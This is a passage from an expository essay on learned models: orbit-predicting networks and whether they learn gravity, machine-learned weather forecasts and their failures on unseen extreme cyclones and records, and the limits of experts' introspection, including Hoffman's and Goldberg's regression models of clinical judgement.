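| 2 positions | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

This is good evidence that the context length changes what the network represents, but weaker evidence that the network uses the force to make its predictions, because a linear probe shows only that the information is there. Testing whether the network uses it would require edits like those Beckmann and colleagues made to the taxi network. The force was also easier to represent in these simulations because it depended only on the planet's position. Every star had the same pull, and the planets' masses had no effect.

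### What the designers added

Continuous coordinates build in the fact that nearby numbers mean nearby places, which is true of space in general and doesn't favour any particular law. The noise makes long predictions more stable. Limiting the context to two positions, however, depends on knowing something about the law. Liu and colleagues chose that number knowing that Newton's equations are second-order, so the current position and velocity determine the future. Two successive positions supply both.

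The preference for a short-memory rule came from the designers, not from the orbits. Fitting ellipses and calculating forces both reproduce the orbits, and the longer context gave lower prediction error. Anyone who set the context length in the usual way, by testing which one predicts best, would have picked the network that fits ellipses.

But nothing in the design specified that the force points at the star or weakens with the square of the distance, so the network must have learned that from the orbits. An engineer makes a similar design choice when deciding how many past outputs to include in an ARX model. Such a choice can be wrong for a particular record. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varied tenfold, and two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls. The network would need at least three, to measure the acceleration once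 before predicting it again.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the long context and added physical information in other ways. In one version, the network also had to learn to predict each planet's angular momentum, which combines mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this extra task reduced the average error from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun).

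But calculating angular momentum requires the masses, which the network's input did not include. When Christou and colleagues gave both versions the masses and velocities directly, the errors were 0.23 and 0.14, and the extra task helped in only three of the five runs. So much of the original gain may have come from the additional data.

Better orbit predictions still didn't come with accurate forces. The correct direction is simply toward the star, regardless of mass. With 25 known forces per orbit to learn from, the ordinary network's force directions had an average cosine of 0.34 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is a right angle. The best of nine versions reached 0.54, in a comparison based on a single training run.

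### Whether accurate prediction is enough

The network that fits ellipses is the better model for predicting more orbits of the same kind, because its errors are smaller. Someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next month may not need the law that governs its orbit.

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) argues that scientific discovery needs explanation as well as prediction, and calls the orbit study by Vafa and colleagues the starkest case of a gap between them. The paper illustrates the difference with a classic example from the philosophy of science. If we know the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. Both calculations are correct, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the other way round.

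Even this difference affects predictions once someone interferes with the system. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole. Likewise, distinguishing the inverse-square law from the spring law is useful because they give different predictions at radius 2. Much of what an explanation adds, then, is correct predictions about situations outside the record. Liu and colleagues call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model, and speculate that a network that has found the force would perform better on motion unlike anything in its training data.

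So accurate prediction is enough if it holds in every situation where people will use the model. An R² of 0.9999 on new orbits from the same simulator shows high fidelity on only one kind of input. Anyone who wants to rely on the model elsewhere has to test it there or have some other reason to trust it.

Success at a task is even weaker evidence. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied programs that learn to predict and control a simple machine. One program, TD-MPC2, could swing up a pendulum from camera images even though its internal predictions were badly wrong. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the parts trained on rewards and planned using the predictions alone.

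Good predictions and good explanations can also come from different models. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 language models to work out the laws of 22 simulated worlds by choosing experiments, then scored their predictions and written explanations separately. The model with the lowest prediction error did not have the highest explanation score. The strongest models passed in about half the worlds, and even they consistently failed in those with hidden structure, such as invisible particles.

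Whether an account counts as an explanation also depends on what it is compared with. Kepler only described orbits, compared with Newton. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) instead compares him with an imaginary 17th-century neural network that draws a smooth path through the recorded positions of Mars. Kepler does have an explanation by that standard, because he derives the positions from a single ellipse with the sun at one focus.

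A regularity like Kepler's can also lead to the law. *JEPA-Anything* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found patterns inside a predictive network that related a planet's orbital frequency f to the size of its orbit a by f ∝ a^(−1.4991). Kepler's rule gives an exponent of −1.5. In a circular orbit, the acceleration is proportional to f²a, so if f is proportional to a^(−3/2), the acceleration is proportional to a^(−3) × a = a^(−2), which is the inverse-square law. A spring-like pull would instead give every orbit the same frequency. The network had therefore captured enough to distinguish the two laws, but people who already knew Kepler's rule had to look for the pattern, and the step from the pattern to a force came from Newton.

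## The atmosphere and learned weather forecasts

In the orbit studies, the record of positions was complete and the question was whether a network would find the law behind it. Weather forecasters already know the equations for moving air, heat and moisture, but they can't measure the whole atmosphere at any one moment. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, and many clouds and gusts are smaller than the cells of a global forecasting grid. The atmosphere is therefore only partly opaque, and learned models of it have to compete with strong physics-based ones.

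That rival is usually the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It estimates the current state of the atmosphere, then uses the equations to calculate how that state will change. A neural network can instead learn these changes from past weather.

### Learning to step forward six hours

FourCastNet, one of the first global networks of this kind, is a simple example. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, describe it as a mapping from one global state to the next:

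x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ),

where x is the state of the atmosphere, M is the network and θ stands for its adjustable weights. Each state gives 20 variables, such as wind, temperature and pressure, at points a quarter of a degree apart. That makes about a million points and 20 million numbers. The years from 1979 to 2015 supply roughly 54,000 states at six-hour intervals, and training adjusts θ to reduce the difference between the network's output and the state that actually came next.

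A five-day forecast is a free simulation of 20 steps, so errors can build up. A second stage of training therefore makes the network predict two steps in a row. Sun and colleagues also added random noise to the inputs during training, as the planet researchers did, and found that their forecasts were unstable without it. Once trained, such networks run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the leading physical models.

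### A record that is partly modelled

The states in the training record are estimates from a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather everywhere on the grid. A physical model makes a short forecast, and the reanalysis adjusts it towards the available measurements. If the forecast for a town is 20 degrees and a thermometer there reads 22, the reanalysis might give 21. Where measurements are sparse, as over remote ocean, the estimate depends more on the model. Most weather networks use the ERA5 reanalysis, which ECMWF produces with an older version of IFS.

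The "observed behaviour" here is thus partly that of a physical model. This helps the learner, because the record has no gaps and mostly obeys the laws of physics. But a network can match ERA5 closely and still be wrong about the atmosphere. For example, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) points out that ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones.

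The choice of estimate can change the results greatly. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted how often the wind over land in 2020 exceeded the ERA5 record for that place and month. They found 53,345 cases using ERA5's own winds and 338,235 using the finer-scale estimates from which ECMWF starts its operational forecasts.

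The standard used to judge forecasts can also change which forecaster looks better. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, its learned ensemble can seem less skilful at short range than the physical one, IFS, when judged against IFS's own estimate of the weather. The disadvantage disappears when the standard is readings from weather stations and balloons. IFS forecasts presumably share some errors with an estimate made partly with IFS.

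### Why averaging blurs a forecast

Most early weather networks learned by minimising squared error, so they tend to predict the average of the possible outcomes, as a spectrum predictor does when the collision energies are missing. If a storm is equally likely to hit a port with winds of 40 metres per second or miss it and leave winds of 10, the average is 25, which will be wrong either way. Averaging over the places a storm might go also produces a storm that is too broad and too weak.

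Forecasting centres deal with uncertainty by running an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states. A learned ensemble needs a training score that rewards a realistic range of outcomes. One such score is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. It takes the average distance between the ensemble's members and the actual outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between two members picked at random. Lower is better. These are the expected scores for the port:

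| Forecast | Squared error of the average | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Every member predicts 25 | 225 | 15 |
| Every member predicts 40 | 450 | 15 |
| Half predict 10, half predict 40 | 225 | 7.5 |

Squared error can't distinguish the blurred forecast from the ensemble that contains both real possibilities, but the CRPS favours the ensemble.

An ensemble also needs a source of variation among its members. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained ECMWF's network directly on a version of this score. The network receives random noise along with the weather, and *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) explains that it learns to shape the noise into realistic uncertainty about the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's GenCast uses diffusion, which turns noise into a forecast by refining it repeatedly. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) introduced the company's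 later design, FGN, in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. FGN combines four separately trained networks and produces further members by applying learned perturbations to each.

### Forecasts in daily use

ECMWF put its learned model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. Both run alongside its physical model, IFS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS outperforms IFS for most variables, with errors 5 to 15% lower in the medium range. The learned ensemble has 51 members on a 31-kilometre grid, while the physical ensemble uses a 9-kilometre grid. The learned ensemble improves on IFS by up to 25%, though it was worse at some high altitudes. ECMWF upgraded both versions of AIFS in May 2026.

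AIFS predicted hurricane tracks well in 2025, but Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that its intensity forecasts were worse than using the historical average. ECMWF has since built a second learned system that predicts the errors in AIFS's intensity forecasts from the storm's predicted track, strength and surroundings. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* found that the corrected forecasts performed about as well as the leading systems on 2025 storms that were not used to train the correction. According to Lowry, the correction cut the error by a factor of three. So far, it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

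Google DeepMind's cyclone model, described in a paper in *Nature* in August 2026, forecasts global weather in six-hour steps on a quarter-degree grid. The company's *WeatherNext Cyclones* lists separate outputs for each cyclone's maximum wind, central pressure and size. According to its *WeatherNext* (2026), the training data included nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and expert-checked observations of almost 5,000 past storms. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At three days, it was typically off by around 100 kilometres in position and 11 knots in wind speed.

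The intensity results surprised scientists because a cyclone's strength depends on processes near its core that are much smaller than the model's 28-kilometre grid cells. Google DeepMind calls the explanation an open research question. It may be partly that the model learned intensity from observations of storms, so its wind forecasts didn't have to match the weak cyclones in ERA5.

The 2026 season tested the model on new storms. Lowry reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model's track forecasts were more accurate than the center's official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. A method that blends several models and corrects their biases predicted intensity better than both.

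Every hurricane in the comparison was in the Pacific, because the Atlantic's first hurricane of the year didn't form until October. The official forecasters have also used DeepMind's model in preparing their own forecasts since 2025. They give up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes that would disrupt evacuations. By contrast, the model's early tracks for Hurricane Lowell jumped around, even though its errors for that storm were the lowest.

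DeepMind's model did well again when the Atlantic hurricane arrived. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

### Cyclones removed from the record

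All of these tests use weather broadly similar to that in the training record. Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the record contains nothing comparable by removing the strong cyclones from it and retraining FourCastNet.

They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm intensifies. From one training record, they removed all atmospheric states with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. As a control, they made a second record of the same size by removing states at random but keeping all the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each record and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

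The control networks did about as well as the networks trained on the full record. The networks that had never trained on a strong tropical cyclone predicted normal intensification for about a day, until the pressure approached 988 hectopascals. After that, the predicted storms almost stopped strengthening. If the storm's pressure was already below that level when a forecast began, these networks predicted weakening. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the networks trained on the full record fell below 970 hectopascals, as did those from the control networks. Every forecast from the networks without strong cyclones stayed above 980, so a forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate storm.

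The usual tests did not reveal this, because all three sets of networks had similar accuracy on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of the strong ones. The timber program trained at the mill with the kiln failed in the same way on damp boards.

The reduced record did contain pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics often reach them, but those storms didn't help. Unlike tropical cyclones, they draw their energy from temperature contrasts rather than from the heat released when water condenses, and the relationship between low pressure and strong winds is different in them. Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean harmed the forecasts much less. Networks trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific still predicted that all the tested storms there would intensify, and for three of the 13 they did about as well as networks trained on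 the full record. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned to another ocean, as long as the record included storms that worked in a similar way.

Sun and colleagues expect other weather networks to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way, but the experiment covered only FourCastNet, which is now an old design.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested forecasts of real record-breaking weather. They took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each grid point and month, then looked for later values beyond them. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can count many times because it covers many grid points. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast.

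The learned models were generally more accurate than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data.

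*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison was unfair because the three networks are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES gives one possible outcome. Suppose tomorrow's high will be 36 or 40 degrees with equal probability, and the local record is 39. The average is 38, so a perfect average forecast never predicts a record and is 2 degrees too low whenever one occurs. A single run that gives 36 or 40 at random will predict about the right number of records over many such days.

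This explains why the networks predicted too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors. On the days that reach 40, the random run is exactly right half the time and 4 degrees too low the other half, so its root-mean-square error is 2.8 degrees, compared with 2 degrees for the average forecast. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about those days or a tendency to forecast extremes, which would reduce its error on days selected for being extreme. Zhang and colleagues partly ruled out the second possibility by showing that HRES was still more accurate when it and a version of GraphCast had both forecast a record. So the older networks probably did have a real weakness, although Wessel and colleagues cite studies in which a statistical correction revealed that such networks contained more information about extremes than physical forecasts did.

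Wessel and colleagues compared learned ensembles with the physical ensemble on the heat of 2022. The learned ensembles were WeatherNext 2, which uses FGN, and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast. The comparison also included the physical ensemble with a standard statistical correction. The second column below shows how much each of these three improves on the raw physical ensemble's *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none).

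| Ensemble | Improvement for records, 3 days ahead | Observed records per record forecast, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every member, all lead times |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | about 0.97 | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles also did better at every lead time tested, and the results held when checked against weather-station readings. Correcting IFS reduced the number of missed records as much as the networks did, but partly because the corrected forecasts predicted too many records.

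Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to struggle with records because they train on the same history. That now looks wrong, at least for heat. The heat results don't contradict the cyclone experiment, because a record for one place may be ordinary for the planet. London's temperature on 19 July 2022 was higher than in any member of the IFS ensemble forecast made three and a half days earlier, but similar temperatures are common elsewhere in the training data. Sun and colleagues note that weather networks usually scale each variable by its global average and spread, so a value that is extreme for one city may not be extreme on the network's scale. GraphCast also predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, perhaps because similar events had happened in other regions.

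Chalumeau and colleagues tested learned ensembles on cyclones and got a more mixed result. For about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physical ensemble did. A cyclone's track depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium range, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of ECMWF's estimates. The range of wind strengths in the learned forecasts remained close to ERA5's, even though both networks had been trained further on ECMWF's operational estimates, in which cyclones are stronger. The networks did reproduce how wind and pressure vary together in a storm, so they had learned something about its structure.

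### A warmer climate

Networks are harder to test on a future climate because nobody has a record of it. Researchers can look for early signs of error in recent years, which are warmer than most of the training data. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined northern winter temperatures over land in two weather networks, for 2020 to 2025, and in one climate network, for 1996 to 2010. All three networks predicted temperatures that were too cold and resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. The climate network's error was largest in the places and seasons that had warmed the most.

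*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares learned models that simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 given the sea surface temperatures. As a group, they reproduced the historical climate as well as a conventional physical model. However, some underestimated the warming trend, and the models' predictions diverged in tests outside the range of the training data. Models can fit the same historical data about equally well and still disagree about a warmer world, and more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

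Another problem, *WIND* (2026) explains, is that in long simulations, networks started in an artificially warmed atmosphere drift back towards the climate of their training data. FourCastNet similarly weakened cyclones stronger than any it had trained on. Short forecasts seem safer, since a small pull towards the old climate at each step has less time to add up over a few days. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which weather networks kept relatively robust short-range skill under climate change.

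### Physical limits and simulated storms

Researchers can supply some of what is missing by building physics into the network. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes layers that substantially improved rain forecasts by keeping certain outputs within physical bounds. *WIND* uses a stronger constraint in its warming experiments, holding average temperature and moisture at the chosen level at every step while the network generates the weather. This stops the drift, but the researchers choose the amount of warming, so the experiment can't show how much to expect.

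Physical constraints may do little for unseen cyclones. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the inward force from the pressure difference roughly balances the effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the cyclone's centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravity and f depends on latitude. Cyclones in ERA5 obey this equation. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's cyclones violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training record included strong storms. The networks trained on the full record violated it just as badly and still predicted Category 5 storms fairly well, so enforcing the balance would probably not have fixed the forecasts of the networks trained without strong storms.

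Those networks lacked examples. Giving rare storms more weight in training can't help if the record has none, but a physical model can simulate them. One method, *rare-event sampling*, runs many simulations, stops those that are not heading towards an extreme and makes slightly altered copies of those that are. A fast network can help select which simulations to keep. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) applies this approach to a physical climate model.

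In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from real storms instead. They used a weather model that can calculate how small changes in the starting conditions alter the outcome, and used those calculations to find changes that lead to a chosen disaster. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. After small changes to the conditions before it, the storm in the model turned west into the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They found similar cases for four other hurricanes.

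Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data. A network trained on them would also learn any errors in the model that produced them, and those errors would be hard to find without observations of such storms. Sun and colleagues preferred physical models to generative networks as the source because nobody had shown that generative networks could produce realistic extremes beyond their training data. Everyday forecasts also still depend on physical models, because most learned systems start from a state that a physical model helped to estimate, although the first networks that forecast directly from observations have appeared.

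## Clinicians who cannot say how they judge

Unlike the atmosphere, a physician can answer questions about how she reaches her conclusions. If her answers were accurate, a program could learn from them and check each step of its reasoning against hers. A premise of the 1981 argument is that many experts can't describe their reasoning accurately. Psychologists have disagreed about this for half a century, and experts' accuracy seems to depend on what they have to report and when.

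### Whether people know why they decided

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against such accounts. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

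Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who explain a choice usually aren't remembering how they made it. They work out a plausible reason, as anyone else could. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague gave participants a job application from a woman who wanted to be a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants rated her on four qualities, then estimated how much each detail had affected each rating. A second group guessed, without reading the application, how such details would affect their own ratings.

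The two groups gave similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both were right about which details affected the ratings of intelligence, and the participants' estimates correlated at 0.94 with the true effects. For the other three qualities the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the second group did no worse, so making the judgements had given the participants no advantage. But the researchers chose combinations they expected people to get wrong, so these results don't show how often people are wrong in general.

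Professionals did somewhat better. Several studies had asked clinical psychologists or stockbrokers how much weight they gave to each piece of information, and compared their answers with weights fitted to their actual judgements. The two sets of weights differed seriously, but nearly always agreed to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the professionals were reciting rules from their training. They suggested asking each stockbroker what weights a colleague used. If those answers predicted the broker's own judgements as well as the weights the broker reported using, there would be no reason to attribute the agreement to introspection.

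Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended *think-aloud* studies, in which people say what is on their minds while they do a task instead of explaining themselves afterwards. They theorised that people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. People who are later asked about something they never attended to have to guess, and Ericsson and Simon argued that this explains the inaccurate reports in the earlier research. When the timing is right, reports can match behaviour very closely. In one card-sorting experiment they cite, people put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

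The same theory predicts that experts will leave steps out of their reports. With practice, deliberate steps become automatic and no longer appear in short-term memory. In another experiment, people learned pairs of words with the help of linking words from earlier lists. Those who practised for ten extra rounds were less likely to report using the links. A radiologist has had years of practice, so her think-aloud report may be accurate and still omit most of what she does.

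Nisbett and Wilson's article may be the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) noted in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental research programme had continued the work. A more recent test gave a result more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices.

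The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. When the researchers left out participants who had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, the figures were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A separate group of observers studied the same choices and earned money for accurate answers, but their correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the people who made the choices did have an advantage this time. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for the homes.

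These conditions were favourable, because the attributes were labelled on the screen and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. The participants were also expressing preferences, whereas a clinician is trying to be right about a patient. Even for preferences, the results vary. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) examined how parents choose schools and found an average correlation of only 0.39 between the weights behind their choices and their ratings of each attribute's importance. In about 16% of cases, parents' stated weights would have led to a different choice.

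### The interview bottleneck

Programmers ran into the same difficulty when they built *expert systems*, programs that give advice by applying a store of rules. They usually interviewed a specialist and wrote rules based on the answers. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had identified this step as the field's bottleneck. Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh tested whether the step was equally difficult for all skills, and found that the more complex a skill was, the less of it experts could put into words.

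Michie proposed instead that a program work out the rules from examples, as an apprentice does. In the 1970s, researchers in Illinois compared the two methods on 19 soybean diseases. Interviews with a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, produced rules that correctly diagnosed 83% of 376 new cases. The rules a program induced from 307 earlier cases diagnosed all but one of the new cases correctly. Jacobsen improved his rules until they reached 93%, then adopted the program's rules for his own reference.

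This shows that the interviews had produced poor rules. It doesn't show that the program had captured Jacobsen's skill, because the program learned from the confirmed diagnoses in the 307 examples and could do better than a program that copied his judgments. In another of Michie's examples, a student named Helmut Braun wanted a program to forecast the Dow Jones share index 14 days ahead. He could train it to match a professional forecaster's past predictions or the index's actual movements, and he tried both.

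Learning from examples still requires the expert to say which features to record. Michie thought experts had no trouble with this, apart from listing some features that turned out to be unnecessary. Bloomfield, in *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, was less confident. Experts who can't fully explain their decisions may also be unable to name every feature they respond to, or to choose examples that cover what they know.

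Bloomfield also showed how far an induced rule can be from the rule behind the examples. He gave Expert-Ease, a commercial program of the time, ten pairs of whole numbers, each labelled "yes" if the two numbers were equal and "no" otherwise. The program could only compare each number with fixed values, so it did not find the rule "X equals Y". Instead, it divided the plane of possible pairs into blocks of "yes" and "no" that fitted all ten examples. An expert might find such a rule plausible even if she had never used it.

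The premise that experts introspect poorly is therefore too broad. People can often report deliberate steps as they take them, and sometimes roughly how much weight they gave to clearly labelled features. Their reports are much less reliable for automatic steps and for influences that seem implausible, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Experts' most practised judgements probably involve a lot of both. The argument requires only that experts' accounts be too unreliable to use without checking, and the usual check is against their behaviour. Even Morris and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's reports by comparing them with weights fitted to their choices.

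### Fitting a formula to a judge

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out how to fit such weights to a clinician. The researcher gives the clinician, or *judge*, a set of cases, each described by the same list of numbers, such as test scores. These numbers are the *cues*. The judge rates every case, and the researcher uses linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

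J = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ.

Here J is the predicted rating, the x's are the cues and the w's are the weights. The method is the same as for the ARX model of the Gripen, except that the cases have no order in time. The model is fitted only to the judge's ratings and doesn't use the true diagnoses.

The fit is often very good. One of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, and the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.948 with his ratings. That is about as high as it could be, because when he rated the same people again several days later, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.876. A second judge's ratings were harder to predict. Even after Hoffman allowed for this judge's inconsistency, the formula left 17.7% of the variation unexplained, so the judge was probably doing something systematic that a weighted sum can't express. *Judgement analysis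 of case severity and future risk of disability* found that such formulas explained an average of 78% of the variation in Irish general practitioners' ratings of severity in patients with back pain, and 71% of the variation in their ratings of the risk of future disability.

Judges may believe their methods are more complicated than a weighted sum. A psychologist whom Hoffman calls D described at length how he rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He said that some scores mattered only in pairs and others only when they were extreme. A formula built to follow this description had a correlation of 0.88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the eight scores reached 0.91. Hoffman remarks that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he admits that one psychologist is a very small sample.

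Hoffman also warned against reading such a formula as a description of the judge's thinking. Suppose J = X + Y predicts a judge's ratings perfectly, and X and Y are never negative. Then J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them perfectly too, because the expression under the root is (X + Y)². The two formulas are behaviourally equivalent, like the two manufacturers' versions of the sealed box, even though the second squares, multiplies and takes a root where the first only adds.

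Hoffman took the word *paramorphic* from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. A regression formula for a judge's ratings is similarly correct at one level of description but doesn't show the structure underneath. Mineralogists can tell the crystals apart with an optical test. The equivalent for a judge would be evidence other than ratings, such as a think-aloud report.

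### Models that beat the people they copy

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether such a formula might be more accurate than the judge it came from. He used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had examined 861 psychiatric patients' results on a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, with one weight for each of the questionnaire's 11 scales.

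He then measured the *validity* (the correlation between ratings and the patients' actual diagnoses) of both the psychologists and their formulas. The average psychologist had a validity of 0.28 and the average formula 0.31. The most accurate psychologist reached 0.39 and the most accurate formula 0.43. Of the 29 formulas, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the psychologists they copied, and none was much worse.

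The formulas also did well on new patients. When Goldberg fitted them to half of the cases and tested them on the other half, 86% of the formulas still beat the psychologists they modelled. When he fitted them to only 86 cases and tested them on the remaining 775, 72% did.

The formulas' advantage was small and didn't appear in every group of patients. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and in one group of 181, the average psychologist had a validity of 0.20, compared with 0.13 for the average formula. The true diagnoses were themselves human judgements, and the sample included only patients whom clinicians had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Even so, a program could learn only from a psychologist's ratings, with no information about the true diagnoses, and end up more accurate than the psychologist.

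Goldberg cites an even more surprising case, in which participants learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour according to a rule that was not a weighted sum. After training, one participant's judgements correlated 0.84 with the right answers. A weighted sum fitted to those judgements reached 0.89.

### Why the less faithful copy wins

People judge inconsistently. A psychologist might rate a profile 7 on Monday and, after a bad night's sleep, give an identical one 5 on Thursday. A formula fitted to many of her ratings would give both profiles the same number, perhaps 6. The *lens model equation*, which Goldberg took from earlier research by Kenneth Hammond and others, shows how much this inconsistency matters.

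Put the true outcomes and the judge's ratings on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and regress each of them on the cues. This splits each into a part that a weighted sum of the cues can predict and a remainder that it can't. Four numbers then describe the situation:

- *Predictability*, Rₑ, is the correlation between the outcomes and their predicted part.
- *Consistency*, Rₛ, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and their predicted part.
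- *Matching*, G, is the correlation between the two predicted parts. It is high if the judge weights the cues in roughly the right proportions.
- *Unmodelled knowledge*, C, is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive if the judge gets something right that the weighted sum misses.

In a regression, the remainder has no correlation with the cues, so it has none with any weighted sum of them. The correlation between ratings and outcomes therefore comes from only two sources, the match between the predicted parts and the match between the remainders. The predicted parts have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). The judge's validity is therefore

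r(judge) = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

The formula's output is only the predicted part of the ratings. Its covariance with the outcomes is G·Rₑ·Rₛ, and dividing by its standard deviation, Rₛ, gives

r(model) = G·Rₑ.

If the judge has no unmodelled knowledge, her validity equals the model's validity multiplied by her consistency. The model's validity must therefore be higher than hers, unless she is perfectly consistent or has no validity. The table gives an invented example, followed by Goldberg's figures for all 861 patients.

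| Judge | Rₑ | Rₛ | G | C | Judge's validity | Model's validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
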